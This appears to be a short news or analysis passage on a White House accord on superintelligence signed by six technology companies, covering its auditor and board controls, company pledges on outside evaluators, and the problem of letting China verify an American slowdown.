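Four days after the announcement, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force and doesn't cover Chinese companies. It could still be a small step towards verification, because the American government must be able to check whether American companies are holding back before it can prove to China that they are.

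Some companies have gone further. Anthropic committed in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for coordination within the industry and between countries. Rendall and colleagues report that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had by contrast stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

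Beijing has little reason to believe American talk of restraint while the American president says that whoever wins AI wins. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments pay more attention to actions than to words. Even if the United States slowed down, he would not expect China's view of it to change much at first. American officials would probably have to let China verify the slowdown, and an auditor who reports to an American company's board can't provide that verification.
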